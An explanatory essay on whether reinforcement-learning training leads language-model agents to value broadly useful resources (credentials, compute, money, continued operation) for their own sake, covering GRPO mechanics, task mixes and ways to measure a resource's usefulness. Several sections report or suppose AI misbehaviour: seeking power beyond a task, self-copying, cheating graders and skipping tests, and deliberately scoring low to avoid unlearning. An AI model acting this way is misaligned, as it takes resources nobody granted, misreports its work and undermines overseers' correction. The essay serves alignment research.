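# Which instrumental goals are most broadly useful to language-model agents in training

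## How are language-model agents trained, and on what tasks?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the behavior that led to high scores more likely. Tasks such as fixing a bug and issuing a refund that complies with a shop's return policy have little in common on the surface, but some of the same means help with both, such as finding out the current situation before changing anything.

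An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else, and an intrinsic goal for its own sake. Money is an instrumental goal for someone who saves to buy a house, but an intrinsic one for a miser who keeps saving with nothing to buy. An observer can't tell the two people apart until saving no longer serves a purpose. The same difficulty arises with a language model, because an observer has to infer its goals mostly from what it does.

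According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system of almost any design would tend to improve itself, protect itself and its goals, and acquire resources, unless its designers counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that some means raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The argument concerns what would help an agent that already has a goal and reasons well about it, and does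 not imply that the agent will come to value any of these means for its own sake.

Bostrom considered a range of possible goals, but language-model agents are trained on a particular collection of tasks, so in principle one can count how many of those tasks a given resource helps with. Six resources are worth counting: information, stored notes, credentials and permissions, compute (processor time and calls to further models), money, and continued operation. A resource's breadth of usefulness is the share of tasks in which having it raises the chance of success, though more formal definitions exist. The environment may supply a widely useful resource at the start, so that the agent doesn't have to seek it, while other resources take effort to get. The main questions are how often each resource helps, how often an agent must act to get it, and whether breadth of usefulness predicts which resources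 an agent will come to value for their own sake. Nobody has published a count of training tasks by resource, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from descriptions of training environments, experiments that remove a resource, step-by-step records of what agents did, benchmarks and incidents.

### What happens in an episode

Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings, such as a file system or a simulated application, that determine what those actions do. A task consists of a prompt, which states the objective, and a grader, which measures how far the model met it. People in the field use these terms loosely. Some use "environment" for a single container (a sealed-off virtual computer) with one task in it, while others use it for a whole collection. An episode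 is one complete attempt at a task. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a training system, divides an episode into turns, each consisting of one request to the model and its response.

The web essay *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* gives the example of a Linux container in which a web service will not start because of a faulty configuration file or a wrong file permission. The agent's task, given in the prompt, is to get the service running. The model writes a command, a layer of software called the scaffold executes it and appends the output to the model's context, and the model writes the next command. When the episode ends, a hidden test checks only whether the service responds, so an agent that guessed the fix correctly gets the same score as one that read the error log.

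Other graders are less strict. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains tool-using agents in synthetic applications, awards 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. For office tasks, *Maco-RL* (2026) combines checks of the environment's final state with a language model's judgment, and rounds any score of 0.70 or more up to 1. Some developers also subtract points for malformed tool calls. None of these graders rewards an agent just for holding information or credentials. Such resources mostly earn reward only through what the agent achieves with them. Search training comes closest to an exception. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that scores the final answer first but sometimes adds a signal for the quality of intermediate search results.

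### One update, step by step

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works by comparing several attempts at the same task. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, sets out one version in detail. The model makes *G* separate attempts at a task, between 8 and 128 depending on the domain. The grader gives attempt *i* a score *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the algorithm converts the score into an advantage:

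*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The training algorithm then makes every token (word fragment) that the model wrote more likely if the attempt had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It skips text from the environment, such as command output. It also averages over the tokens of each attempt, so that long attempts do not outweigh short ones. Because long attempts take time to finish, some contain text generated by weights up to five updates old, and a correction factor capped at 2 adjusts for the difference between the old and current weights.

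Suppose the model tries to repair the web service eight times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm does not identify which steps led to success, so if a successful agent read the error log, listed an irrelevant directory and then corrected the configuration file, all three actions become more likely.

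The algorithm separates useful steps from useless ones by comparing attempts. Suppose both successful attempts included reading the log, but only one of the six failures did. Reading the log then receives a net advantage of about 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = 2.88, and the model will do it more often. If all eight attempts had included it, the two gains and six losses would cancel out, and the update would give log-reading no net reinforcement, however indispensable it was. These sums are approximate because they ignore differences in length and context between the attempts. Likewise, the comparison directly reinforces obtaining a resource only if some attempts obtain it and others do not, so it gives no direct reinforcement for a resource that the environment supplies to every attempt or that the model already seeks every time.

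A habit common to every attempt still persists, and it may have come from something other than reward. Developers also train models to imitate recorded episodes, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Barber and Denain report that laboratories use successful attempts in this way, and the developers of *K2-Horizon* followed reinforcement learning with a long round of imitation, mainly of episodes that two other companies' models had generated. Because imitation does not compare attempts, it makes every step in a chosen episode more likely, including steps that every attempt had in common. An agent's tendency to seek some resource may therefore not come from the rewards in its own training, which makes the tendency harder to predict from those rewards.

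When every attempt at a task gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. *K2-Horizon* discards such groups of attempts, as does *Rufus-Air* (2026) when training coding agents. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds on about 70% of attempts. A model therefore learns only from tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and this set changes as the model improves. A resource that helps only with tasks far beyond the model's ability, or only with tasks it has mastered, has no influence on what it learns, however common those tasks are.

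It also matters whether one model is trained on all the tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA ran a single stage of reinforcement learning across all its available environments, from terminal and office work to chat. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes using GRPO to train a separate specialist for each domain, then training one final model to match the specialists' output. The K2-Horizon developers also trained specialists, but merged their weights. A search specialist gets no training signal about what is useful in office work. If usefulness across many domains does turn a means into a goal, the effect should be stronger when one model trains on all of them, though merging could also strengthen a habit that several specialists share.

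### What is known of the task mix

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not disclosed what share of their reinforcement learning goes to coding, browsing or other tasks, and they buy many of their environments under private contracts. Outsiders learn about the training from interviews, reporting on those purchases, and developers of open models, who disclose more.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and at newer and leading laboratories, half in calls and half in writing. The interviewees agreed that mathematics and coding tasks came first because their answers are easy to check. These remain the most common tasks, though mathematics may be shrinking. The main growth was in office workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, and one founder expected these to "explode" during 2026. Demand was also rising for longer tasks that run through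 several applications from start to finish. Environment sellers have an interest in describing a growing market, but buyers gave much the same account. The 18 interviews can't be used to estimate each type of task's share.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reached similar conclusions by looking at what AI companies buy. They found that coding environments were in the highest demand. They reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of cloned websites, at about $20,000 each, to train its browsing agent. They also reported that Anthropic was expanding from code into computer use and biology, and that Google mostly bought environments for coding and computer use and was particularly interested in machine-learning tasks.

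Developers of open models have since described training that fits the interviewees' forecast. Maco-RL (November 2026) mixes repository repair with office tasks involving email, calendars and documents. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) adds an environment where an agent answers financial questions by searching company filings. Coding remains central to the field, but even developers that care about it do not always teach it by reinforcement. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team trained specialists in search, office work (which it calls knowledge work), tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, but not in agentic coding. It instead used about 73,000 public repository tasks and 59,000 public terminal tasks, counted before removing duplicates, to generate coding episodes for imitation.

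Published counts of training tasks are rare. The most useful are in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the electronics company Xiaomi. It lists 150,000 search tasks (47% of the agentic total), 120,000 coding tasks (37.5%), which appear to include terminal work, and 50,000 tasks in synthetic applications (16%). Each category's share of training could be quite different from its share of tasks, since developers filter tasks by difficulty, repeat some of them and have the model make more attempts at some than at others.

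Agentic tasks are also only part of reinforcement learning. One stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) consisted of about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use in a simulated workplace and 15% structured-output exercises. A model answering a multiple-choice question has no use for credentials or money, so each of these resources must be useful in a smaller share of all training tasks than of agentic tasks.

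Anyone who trains a model can draw on open collections of training environments. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list 17 that accompanied the Nemotron 3 Super model, covering coding, mathematics, science, reasoning, agentic tasks and safety. Hugging Face's *Environments* page offers coding, notebook, terminal and chat environments. More than 30 researchers and companies contributed to Prime Intellect's public hub before it opened to everyone. An environment's presence in a collection doesn't show how much anyone has used it for training.

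### Eight families of task

Agentic tasks can be roughly grouped into eight families by what the agent acts on, though these families overlap. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), for instance, the only tool available to an agent that repairs code is a shell, so it does its coding through a terminal.

In *coding* tasks, the agent changes an existing program. In a typical task from MCP-Universe RL, the agent gets a real bug report, has to find and fix the cause in the repository, and succeeds if the project's tests then pass. *Terminal work* covers everything else done from a command line, like repairing the broken web service. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses both kinds, with 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. Its graders run hidden tests for the repository tasks and inspect the container's final state for the terminal tasks. *Recursive Synthesis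 for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) has a much larger collection of automatically generated terminal tasks.

*Web and computer use* tasks take place on a website or a desktop. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the agent uses a replica of Airbnb to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) trains its agents on WebShop, an older and simpler text-only shopping site. In *customer service* tasks, the agent also deals with a customer. In the retail example from *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a simulated customer wants to return an item, and the agent must follow a written policy, look up the order, issue the refund and keep up the conversation. The grader compares the shop's database with the correct end state.

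In *search and research* tasks, the agent must answer a question that depends on several linked facts. The K2-Horizon search agent has one tool that returns up to ten documents for a query and another that opens a page. A language model checks the submitted answer against the known one. *Office workflows* are tasks such as building a pivot table of revenue by region from a raw spreadsheet.

The last two families are the least documented. In *machine-learning engineering*, an agent trains or improves a model. Barber and Denain mention an environment based on nanoGPT speedrunning, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. In a *business simulation*, an agent runs a company over many simulated days. The best-known example is Vending-Bench, a benchmark that Andon Labs introduced in 2025. The agent starts with 500 dollars and a vending machine, and must order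 stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. It is not publicly known whether any laboratory trains on such simulations.

The table gives published figures for length and quantity. A dash means none of the works named above gives a figure for that family. Where a length has two values, the first is from early in training and the second is from late in training.

| Family | Length of an episode | Number of tasks |
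|---|---|---|
| Coding | – | 120,000 (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*) |
| Terminal work | about 20 turns, then over 30 (*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*) | 37,484 (same work) |
| Web and computer use | at most 15 turns in WebShop (*Outcome-Mass Alignment*) | – |
| Customer service | 13 turns, then 19, for tool-use tasks of which some include a simulated user (*K2-Horizon*) | – |
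| Search and research | 54,000 tokens, then 62,000 (*K2-Horizon*) | 150,000 (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*) |
| Office workflows | 20 turns, then 14 (*K2-Horizon*) | 5,600 (same work) |
| Machine-learning engineering | – | – |
| Business simulation | – | – |

Coding has no turn count in the table, but its episodes are long. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that NVIDIA trained software engineering in a separate stage because the attempts took much longer to generate than those in other environments and slowed everything down. Most of the other published episodes last a few dozen turns at most. That is short compared with the work developers now want from agents, and the leading laboratories may well train on much longer episodes. Turn counts are also an inconsistent measure of episode length. The K2-Horizon office episodes had fewer turns late in training but more tokens (36,000, up from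 27,000), because each turn grew longer. In search, about 84% of an episode's tokens were text that the tools returned.

The published figures are too sparse to assign firm percentages to the eight families. Coding (including terminal work) and search have the largest published counts. Office work was growing through 2026, and customer service is probably part of the tool-use tasks that developers count together. The shares of machine-learning engineering and business simulation could be anywhere from negligible to substantial. This uncertainty matters most for a resource like money, which an agent can hardly do without in a business simulation but seldom needs when fixing a bug. How broadly useful money is depends heavily on business simulation's share of training, which no laboratory has disclosed.

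## Why would a broadly useful means become a goal in itself?

An agent can use a resource in most of its tasks without valuing it for its own sake. For example, it could look for credentials only when a task requires them and still score well throughout training. There is still reason to expect that the resource could become a goal in itself, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded actions, and the same actions can result from treating the resource as a means or as an end.

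### From rewarded actions to valued resources

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that agents may come to seek power for its own sake. Turner's examples of power include money and compute. The argument runs as follows:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce behavior that completes tasks reliably, and the behavior will generalize.
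3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The system will complete those tasks by gaining it.
5. Training will therefore reinforce power-gaining actions repeatedly.
6. The strengthened circuits may favor gaining power for the system itself, and not only for the user's benefit.

Most of the dispute is about step 6. Turner has called it likely and, more cautiously, said it has a decent chance of being true. Steps 3 and 5 are empirical, and how well they hold will vary by resource.

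Suppose an agent is repairing a web service and finds a database password in a configuration file. It might copy the password only after checking that the task needs database access, or it might copy every password it finds. If copying carries no penalty and the grader tests only whether the service runs, indiscriminate copying scores as well as selective copying. On tasks where the password is useless, attempts that copied it succeed as often as attempts that did not, so GRPO gives them the same advantage on average. The agent therefore gets no training signal to check first. A tight turn limit or a length penalty changes this, because needless copying then lowers the reward.

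The more broadly useful a resource is, the fewer chances an agent has to learn when not to seek it. If a resource helps with 90% of tasks, training reinforces getting it on many of them, and the agent can learn to leave it alone only on the other 10%. If it helps with 20%, the agent has far more chances to learn this. This doesn't apply to a resource that the environment supplies.

Turner describes a weak and a strong form of the resulting tendency. In the weak form, an agent reserves a little more compute than its experiments need, which is wasteful but looks more like a statistical bias than a plan. In the strong form, it copies itself to other hardware in case something happens to the original. Neither form requires a long-term goal. Turner drew two predictions, which were meant to apply to systems built within about three years:

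- Agentic systems will be easier to steer toward seeking power than toward other goals.
- They will seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that don't seem to belong to any larger plan.

Turner conceded that these are imprecise. The first is also hard to use as evidence, because a flexible model is easy to steer toward many things. The second is more informative, because an agent that wanted resources only as a means should have some use in mind for them.

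Some readers objected that even a competent agent with no intrinsic goals would show this pattern. Keeping spare compute is like buying insurance, which is sensible even though it usually turns out to be unnecessary. An agent also can't work out the reason for every step afresh, so it has to follow some rules without re-examining them. The objection is a good one as long as the agent is unsure what it will need, but it is weaker when the agent knows that the resource has no further use, because an agent that was only insuring itself would then stop.

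### Which motivations training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) gives a more general account of how reinforcement could produce goals. The model's basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. One could estimate a pattern's influence by removing it and measuring how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it represents as leading to some outcome. Training selects a motivation to the extent that the behavior it causes leads the training algorithm to increase the motivation's influence.

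Mallen's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model (a model trained to judge outputs). The agent's actions affect the code, which affects how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives. These determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when the developer deploys the agent. We can predict how strongly training will select for a motivation by finding what it aims at in this causal chain and asking whether pursuing that aim would raise the reward.

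Gathering resources comes early in the chain. It eventually leads to reward, so training can select for it, but Mallen points out in a footnote that a goal in this position does not produce the best possible score by itself. For example, an agent that only gathered credentials would never fix the bug. At most, selection would produce an agent that wants resources alongside other things, such as passing tests. Mallen calls such a mixture of motivations a kludge. Long-term power comes at the other end of the chain, because an agent gets it only after training has given it influence. An agent that wants long-term power might score well in order to be deployed, whether or not its training tasks involved gathering resources.

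Training could give an agent a general motivation to acquire resources rather than many narrow rules, such as looking in one particular file for one kind of password. According to Mallen, training updates a widely applicable pattern in more contexts, so the pattern changes more overall. Language models learn general rules of text more than individual passages for the same reason. A narrow rule also does nothing in an unfamiliar environment, where a general motivation can still improve the score and gain further influence.

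Mallen makes this point chiefly about seeking reward or influence. It gives weaker support for seeking resources, because scoring well is useful in every training task by definition, while any particular resource is useful in only some. If training favors more general motivations, it should favor a drive to score well over a drive to hold credentials. Mallen also allows that narrow motivations might suffice if developers use only a few kinds of reward function. Training would then put little pressure on the agent to develop general ones.

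The same work describes how an instrumental goal could become terminal (intrinsic). A model might seek reward only because it wants to be deployed and pursue some distant aim. During training, seeking reward is all it ever needs to do. The computation connecting reward to the distant aim doesn't affect its behavior, so that computation may disappear, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up by Mallen, repeats the argument and adds that the extra reasoning might never arise.

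Both discussions concern reward, and the argument does not fully apply to credentials or money. A model that pursues a resource as a means has to judge whether the task calls for it. If training includes many tasks where the resource is useless and collecting it wastes turns, training keeps rewarding that judgment, so it should survive. The judgment is most likely to weaken when the resource is almost always useful and easy to get.

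Misers show that a learner can come to value a means for its own sake. But concerns about status and security may partly explain why misers hoard money, and these concerns have no obvious counterpart in GRPO.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), written to accompany the AI 2027 scenario, gives a rough sense of how seriously forecasters take this possibility. It lists six hypotheses about the goals of Agent-3, an imagined system that can do a research engineer's work. Three of the scenario's authors gave the probability that each hypothesis would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behavior. Several hypotheses can be true together, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

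| Source of the goals | Daniel Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and convergent instrumental goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The fifth hypothesis is broader than Turner's. A proxy is anything that correlates with reward in training, such as the corner of a maze where a small network had always found the cheese, or the score counter in a video game. Convergent instrumental goals are one kind of proxy, and Kokotajlo suggests that they might take the form of curiosity, a drive to accumulate resources, or an aversion to repetitive situations. The authors gave no separate probability for these goals, so the probability they would assign to a drive to accumulate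 resources could be well below 50%.

Kokotajlo also records the objection that convergent goals are rather specific compared with all the other proxies. A coding agent's reward correlates with passing tests, tidy code and short error logs, and most of these are more closely tied to reward than holding credentials is. The best answer for Turner's side is that convergent goals are useful across more kinds of task. Access to the right system helps in both coding and customer service, while passing tests is irrelevant to customer service. The strength of this answer depends on how often each resource actually helps, and on whether the model represents a shop account and a server password as the same sort of thing.

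### When the reward itself pays for the means

In the arguments so far, the agent is rewarded for finishing the task and comes to value the means along the way. A developer can also produce similar behavior directly, by rewarding the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small error in the reward can be enough. Its agent maximizes the reward it is given perfectly, and the error is in the reward itself, so the example does not address whether a correct reward would leave a model with a goal of its own.

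The agent moves among three states: a common state with a true reward of 0 per step, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward *M*. In the common state, a decision to move succeeds with only a small probability *ε* at each step, and takes the agent to the instrumental goal. From there it can stay, or move on to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy is always to move, and its average reward per step is

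*r*<sub>*</sub> = *ε*(*M* − 1) / (1 + 2*ε*)

When *M* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step.

Suppose the developer mistakenly assigns the instrumental goal a reward of *M*/20, or 5, and gets everything else right. Under this faulty reward, a circuit earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the faulty reward will go to the instrumental goal and stay there, so its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any reward for the instrumental goal above about 0.99 has the same effect, and this threshold is less than 1% of the reward for the terminal goal.

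Marklund and colleagues state the result in terms of a state's value, *V*<sub>*</sub>, which measures how much reward above the average the agent can expect from that state onward if it acts optimally. A faulty reward *r̂* conflates reward with value to degree *β* if, for some constants *c* > 0 and *k*,

*c r̂* + *k* = (1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*<sub>*</sub>

where *β* lies above 0 and is at most 1. They prove that for any fixed minimum *β*, however small, the agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal once *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough. In the numerical example, the instrumental goal has a value about 97 higher than the common state and the terminal goal about 99 higher. Value barely distinguishes the means from the end, so a *β* of just over 2% is enough to trap the agent.

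This failure is likely in environments where the agent can't return often to the thing that people want but can easily stay with something that leads there. Marklund and colleagues point to agents that other researchers trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from human feedback. An agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it received learned reward for being close to success.

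The mistake arises naturally when developers learn a reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but choose them for health, yet a common learning method treats the choice as evidence of immediate enjoyment. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose according to expected future reward, and the method compares single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

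This risk is lower in agentic training than it was in the video game because most graders score only the outcome, so an agent can't keep earning reward for holding a resource. The risk is higher where developers reward intermediate steps, as in some search training, or where a learned reward model judges the whole attempt and has learned to give higher scores to attempts that look well prepared.

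### What training might instill instead

The strongest rival to a taste for resources is a drive to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for such a drive in a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what graders reward. In one version, graders rewarded a certain way of writing Python loops while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the alternative. The second version reversed the two preferences. The researchers then measured

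grader gap = (how often the first copy used the style) − (how often the second copy used it)

The gap is large and positive if both copies follow the grader, and negative if they follow the other authority. The team applied the method to successive checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap trended upward during training, while the corresponding gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In a separate check, a model that had learned to cheat its graders had a gap of 86 percentage points on one style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

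This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make behavior depend more on what a model believes earns reward. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use leaves open whether the model values approval for itself or as a means to something else. A model that acts on its beliefs about reward would gather credentials or compute only where it expected them to improve its score. It would therefore gather more broadly useful resources more often in training, but still only as a means.

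Training may also leave a model with habits tied to particular contexts. Højmark and colleagues mention that a model can learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without reasoning about reward. *Stated values, revealed habits*, an essay on AI benchmarks, recommends treating what models choose to do as habit, because talk of preferences and values can mislead. An agent might copy every password it finds in a Linux container but ignore a spare account on a shopping site. Such habits could lead to a lot of needless resource gathering in familiar settings, even if the agent has no general goal of gathering resources. One would also expect such habits if a developer trained separate specialists for each domain.

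Alternatively, the means may stay instrumental. A model that reasons well can work out what each task requires, so it has less use for a built-in preference for the means. Tests of trained models give this view some support. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) estimated that frontier models sought power beyond what their tasks required in at most about 5% of cases. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, 2026) found that such behavior in the open model OLMo-3 rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting rate. Neither result rules out a weak preference that affects behavior only when a resource takes little effort to acquire.

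Another explanation starts before reinforcement learning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each later training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to mention concealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that later training had rewarded that goal.

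On this account, the effect of rewarding an agent for collecting credentials depends on what the act implies about the character. Collecting them fits a conscientious administrator if the user asked for an inventory of credentials, but someone less trustworthy if nobody asked. In the second case, the model may become more acquisitive in general. Some evidence for this comes from coding, where training a model to write insecure code led to broad misbehavior, but training it on the same code with prompts that explicitly asked for insecure code did not. If the persona account is right, counting the tasks a resource helps with would miss much of what determines whether a model values it.

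### Offering an agent something useless

These accounts make different predictions about an agent that knows it has no use for a resource. An agent that wants the resource only as a means should give up nothing to get it, while one that values it intrinsically should be willing to give up at least a little. The useless-resource test therefore checks whether an agent will make a small sacrifice for a resource that cannot help with its task. The sacrifice is necessary because taking a free resource reveals little about whether the agent values it intrinsically.

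In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a small grid, one move at a time, toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent took the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves that were not on a best path took it closer to the key. Another version had two equally good routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

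Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Such an association would be a habit or an expectation about how games work, and neither amounts to valuing keys. The experiment also didn't include a useless object that lacks this association, such as a stone, so it can't show whether the agent was drawn to keys in particular or to any conspicuous object. It does show that a model can handle a resource correctly when the resource is needed and still be drawn to it when it isn't.

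A habit is the hardest alternative to rule out, since a sufficiently general habit of taking credentials would look much like a goal. Changing the circumstances helps somewhat, because an agent with a fixed routine should stop when the resource appears in an unfamiliar form or requires new steps, while an agent with a goal should find another way to get it. Increasing what the agent must give up for the resource also helps, because a routine that ignores the loss will continue until the agent notices it, whereas a preference should weaken gradually.

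The agent may also misunderstand the task. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya, examines a test in which the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 read that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, it would not be deployed and would have to unlearn some of what it knew. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, although the behavior looked like self-protection. When the researchers changed the materials to make the user's intent clearer, the rate fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in another. But the new versions also marked the passage about consequences as not meant for models, or moved it into a change log, so they may also have made the threat less noticeable. A companion piece, *Why did my model do that*, calls such changes to the prompt or environment its most effective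 way of checking explanations, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change has altered. In a useless-resource test, an agent would make a similar mistake if it took a spare credential because it read the credential's presence as a hint to use it.

Caution about future needs is a subtler problem, because an agent can seldom be certain that a resource will stay useless. If acquiring it uses one turn, a small chance of needing it later may justify taking it. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by offering the resource after the agent has finished its work and stating clearly that the episode is about to end and nothing will carry over. The result still depends on whether the agent believes this, and a model trained in environments with hidden tests and incomplete instructions may have good reason not to.

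## How can one measure how broadly a resource helps?

The useless-resource test depends on knowing that a resource can't help with a particular task. Testing whether agents come to value the most broadly useful resources also requires knowing how much each resource helps across all the tasks in training. Both measurements start from how much a resource changes an agent's chance of success.

For a resource *r* and a task *t*, this difference is the gain:

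*g<sub>r</sub>*(*t*) = (chance of success with *r*) − (chance of success without *r*)

If a coding agent fixes a bug in 70% of attempts when it can read the error log and in 40% when it can't, the log's gain on that task is 0.3. A gain can be negative, for example if a long file distracts the agent.

Three numbers summarize the gains over a collection of tasks. Let *w<sub>t</sub>* be the share of training attempts that go to task *t*, so the shares add up to 1.

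- Average gain is the sum of *w<sub>t</sub>* × *g<sub>r</sub>*(*t*) over all tasks.
- Breadth is the total share of tasks whose gain exceeds some threshold *θ*.
- Necessity is the total share of tasks that the agent can complete with *r* but always fails without it.

These numbers can rank resources differently. The table compares two imaginary resources over ten equally common tasks.

| | Notes | Password |
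|---|---|---|
| Effect on the chance of success | from 0.5 to 0.6 in all ten tasks | from 0 to 1 in one task, none in the other nine |
| Average gain | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Breadth (threshold 0.05) | 100% | 10% |
| Necessity | 0% | 10% |

The two resources add equally to the agent's overall success. But if agents come to value a resource for its own sake because it helps across many tasks, the notes are more likely to be valued that way, since the agent never learns on any task to do without them.

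Breadth is sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 would cut the notes' breadth from 100% to zero. But chance differences can exceed a low threshold. Suppose a developer makes 64 attempts with a resource and 64 without it on each task, and the model solves each task half the time. Even if the resource had no effect, it would appear to have a gain above 0.05 in about 27% of tasks. Chance differences affect the average gain much less, because those in opposite directions cancel out.

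The gain from a resource also depends on what else the agent has. If an error log and a debugger each show the cause of a bug, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear useless unless they are removed together. A password may not help an agent that doesn't know the server's address. The gain can also change as the model improves, because it is a difference in one model's success rate.

### Having a resource and getting it

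So far, the agent either has the resource or lacks it, and getting it takes no time or effort. The philosopher Gallow shows why this matters in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help Gallow pursue many ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth and would probably fail.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the same gap in Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. The statement combines a claim about what would help agents reach their goals with a claim about what agents are likely to pursue. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. Agents may not pursue even an easy and useful means, because they care about several things at once. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank to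 get it, even with no risk of being caught.

For an agent in training, the cost of getting a resource is mostly lost turns and added chances of error. If a search finds the resource with probability *q* and its cost lowers the chance of success by *c*, then

gain from seeking = *q* × *g<sub>r</sub>*(*t*) − *c*

Suppose having a password raises an agent's chance of success by 0.4, a search finds it half the time, and the turns spent searching lower that chance by 0.05. Searching then raises the chance of success by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.15. If the environment supplies the password at the start, having it still raises the chance by 0.4, but searching for it lowers the chance by 0.05.

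GRPO never calculates this number, and it can directly reinforce seeking only when attempts at the same task differ in whether they seek. For example, if four of eight attempts search for the password, and three of those succeed along with one of the others, the group's mean score is 4/8 = 0.5. The searchers average 0.75 and the others 0.25. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, gives the searchers an average advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to search.

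More generally, if a share *k* of the attempts search and score *d* higher on average than the rest, the searchers' average is (1 − *k*)*d* above the group mean. In the example, *k* and *d* are both 0.5. If seven of the eight attempts had searched and *d* had stayed the same, the searchers' lead would have been only a quarter as large. Training therefore reinforces a habit less as the habit becomes more common.

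If the environment supplies the password in all eight attempts, the model may even learn not to look for it, because searching only wastes turns. A resource can therefore have a breadth of 100% even if training never reinforces searching for it.

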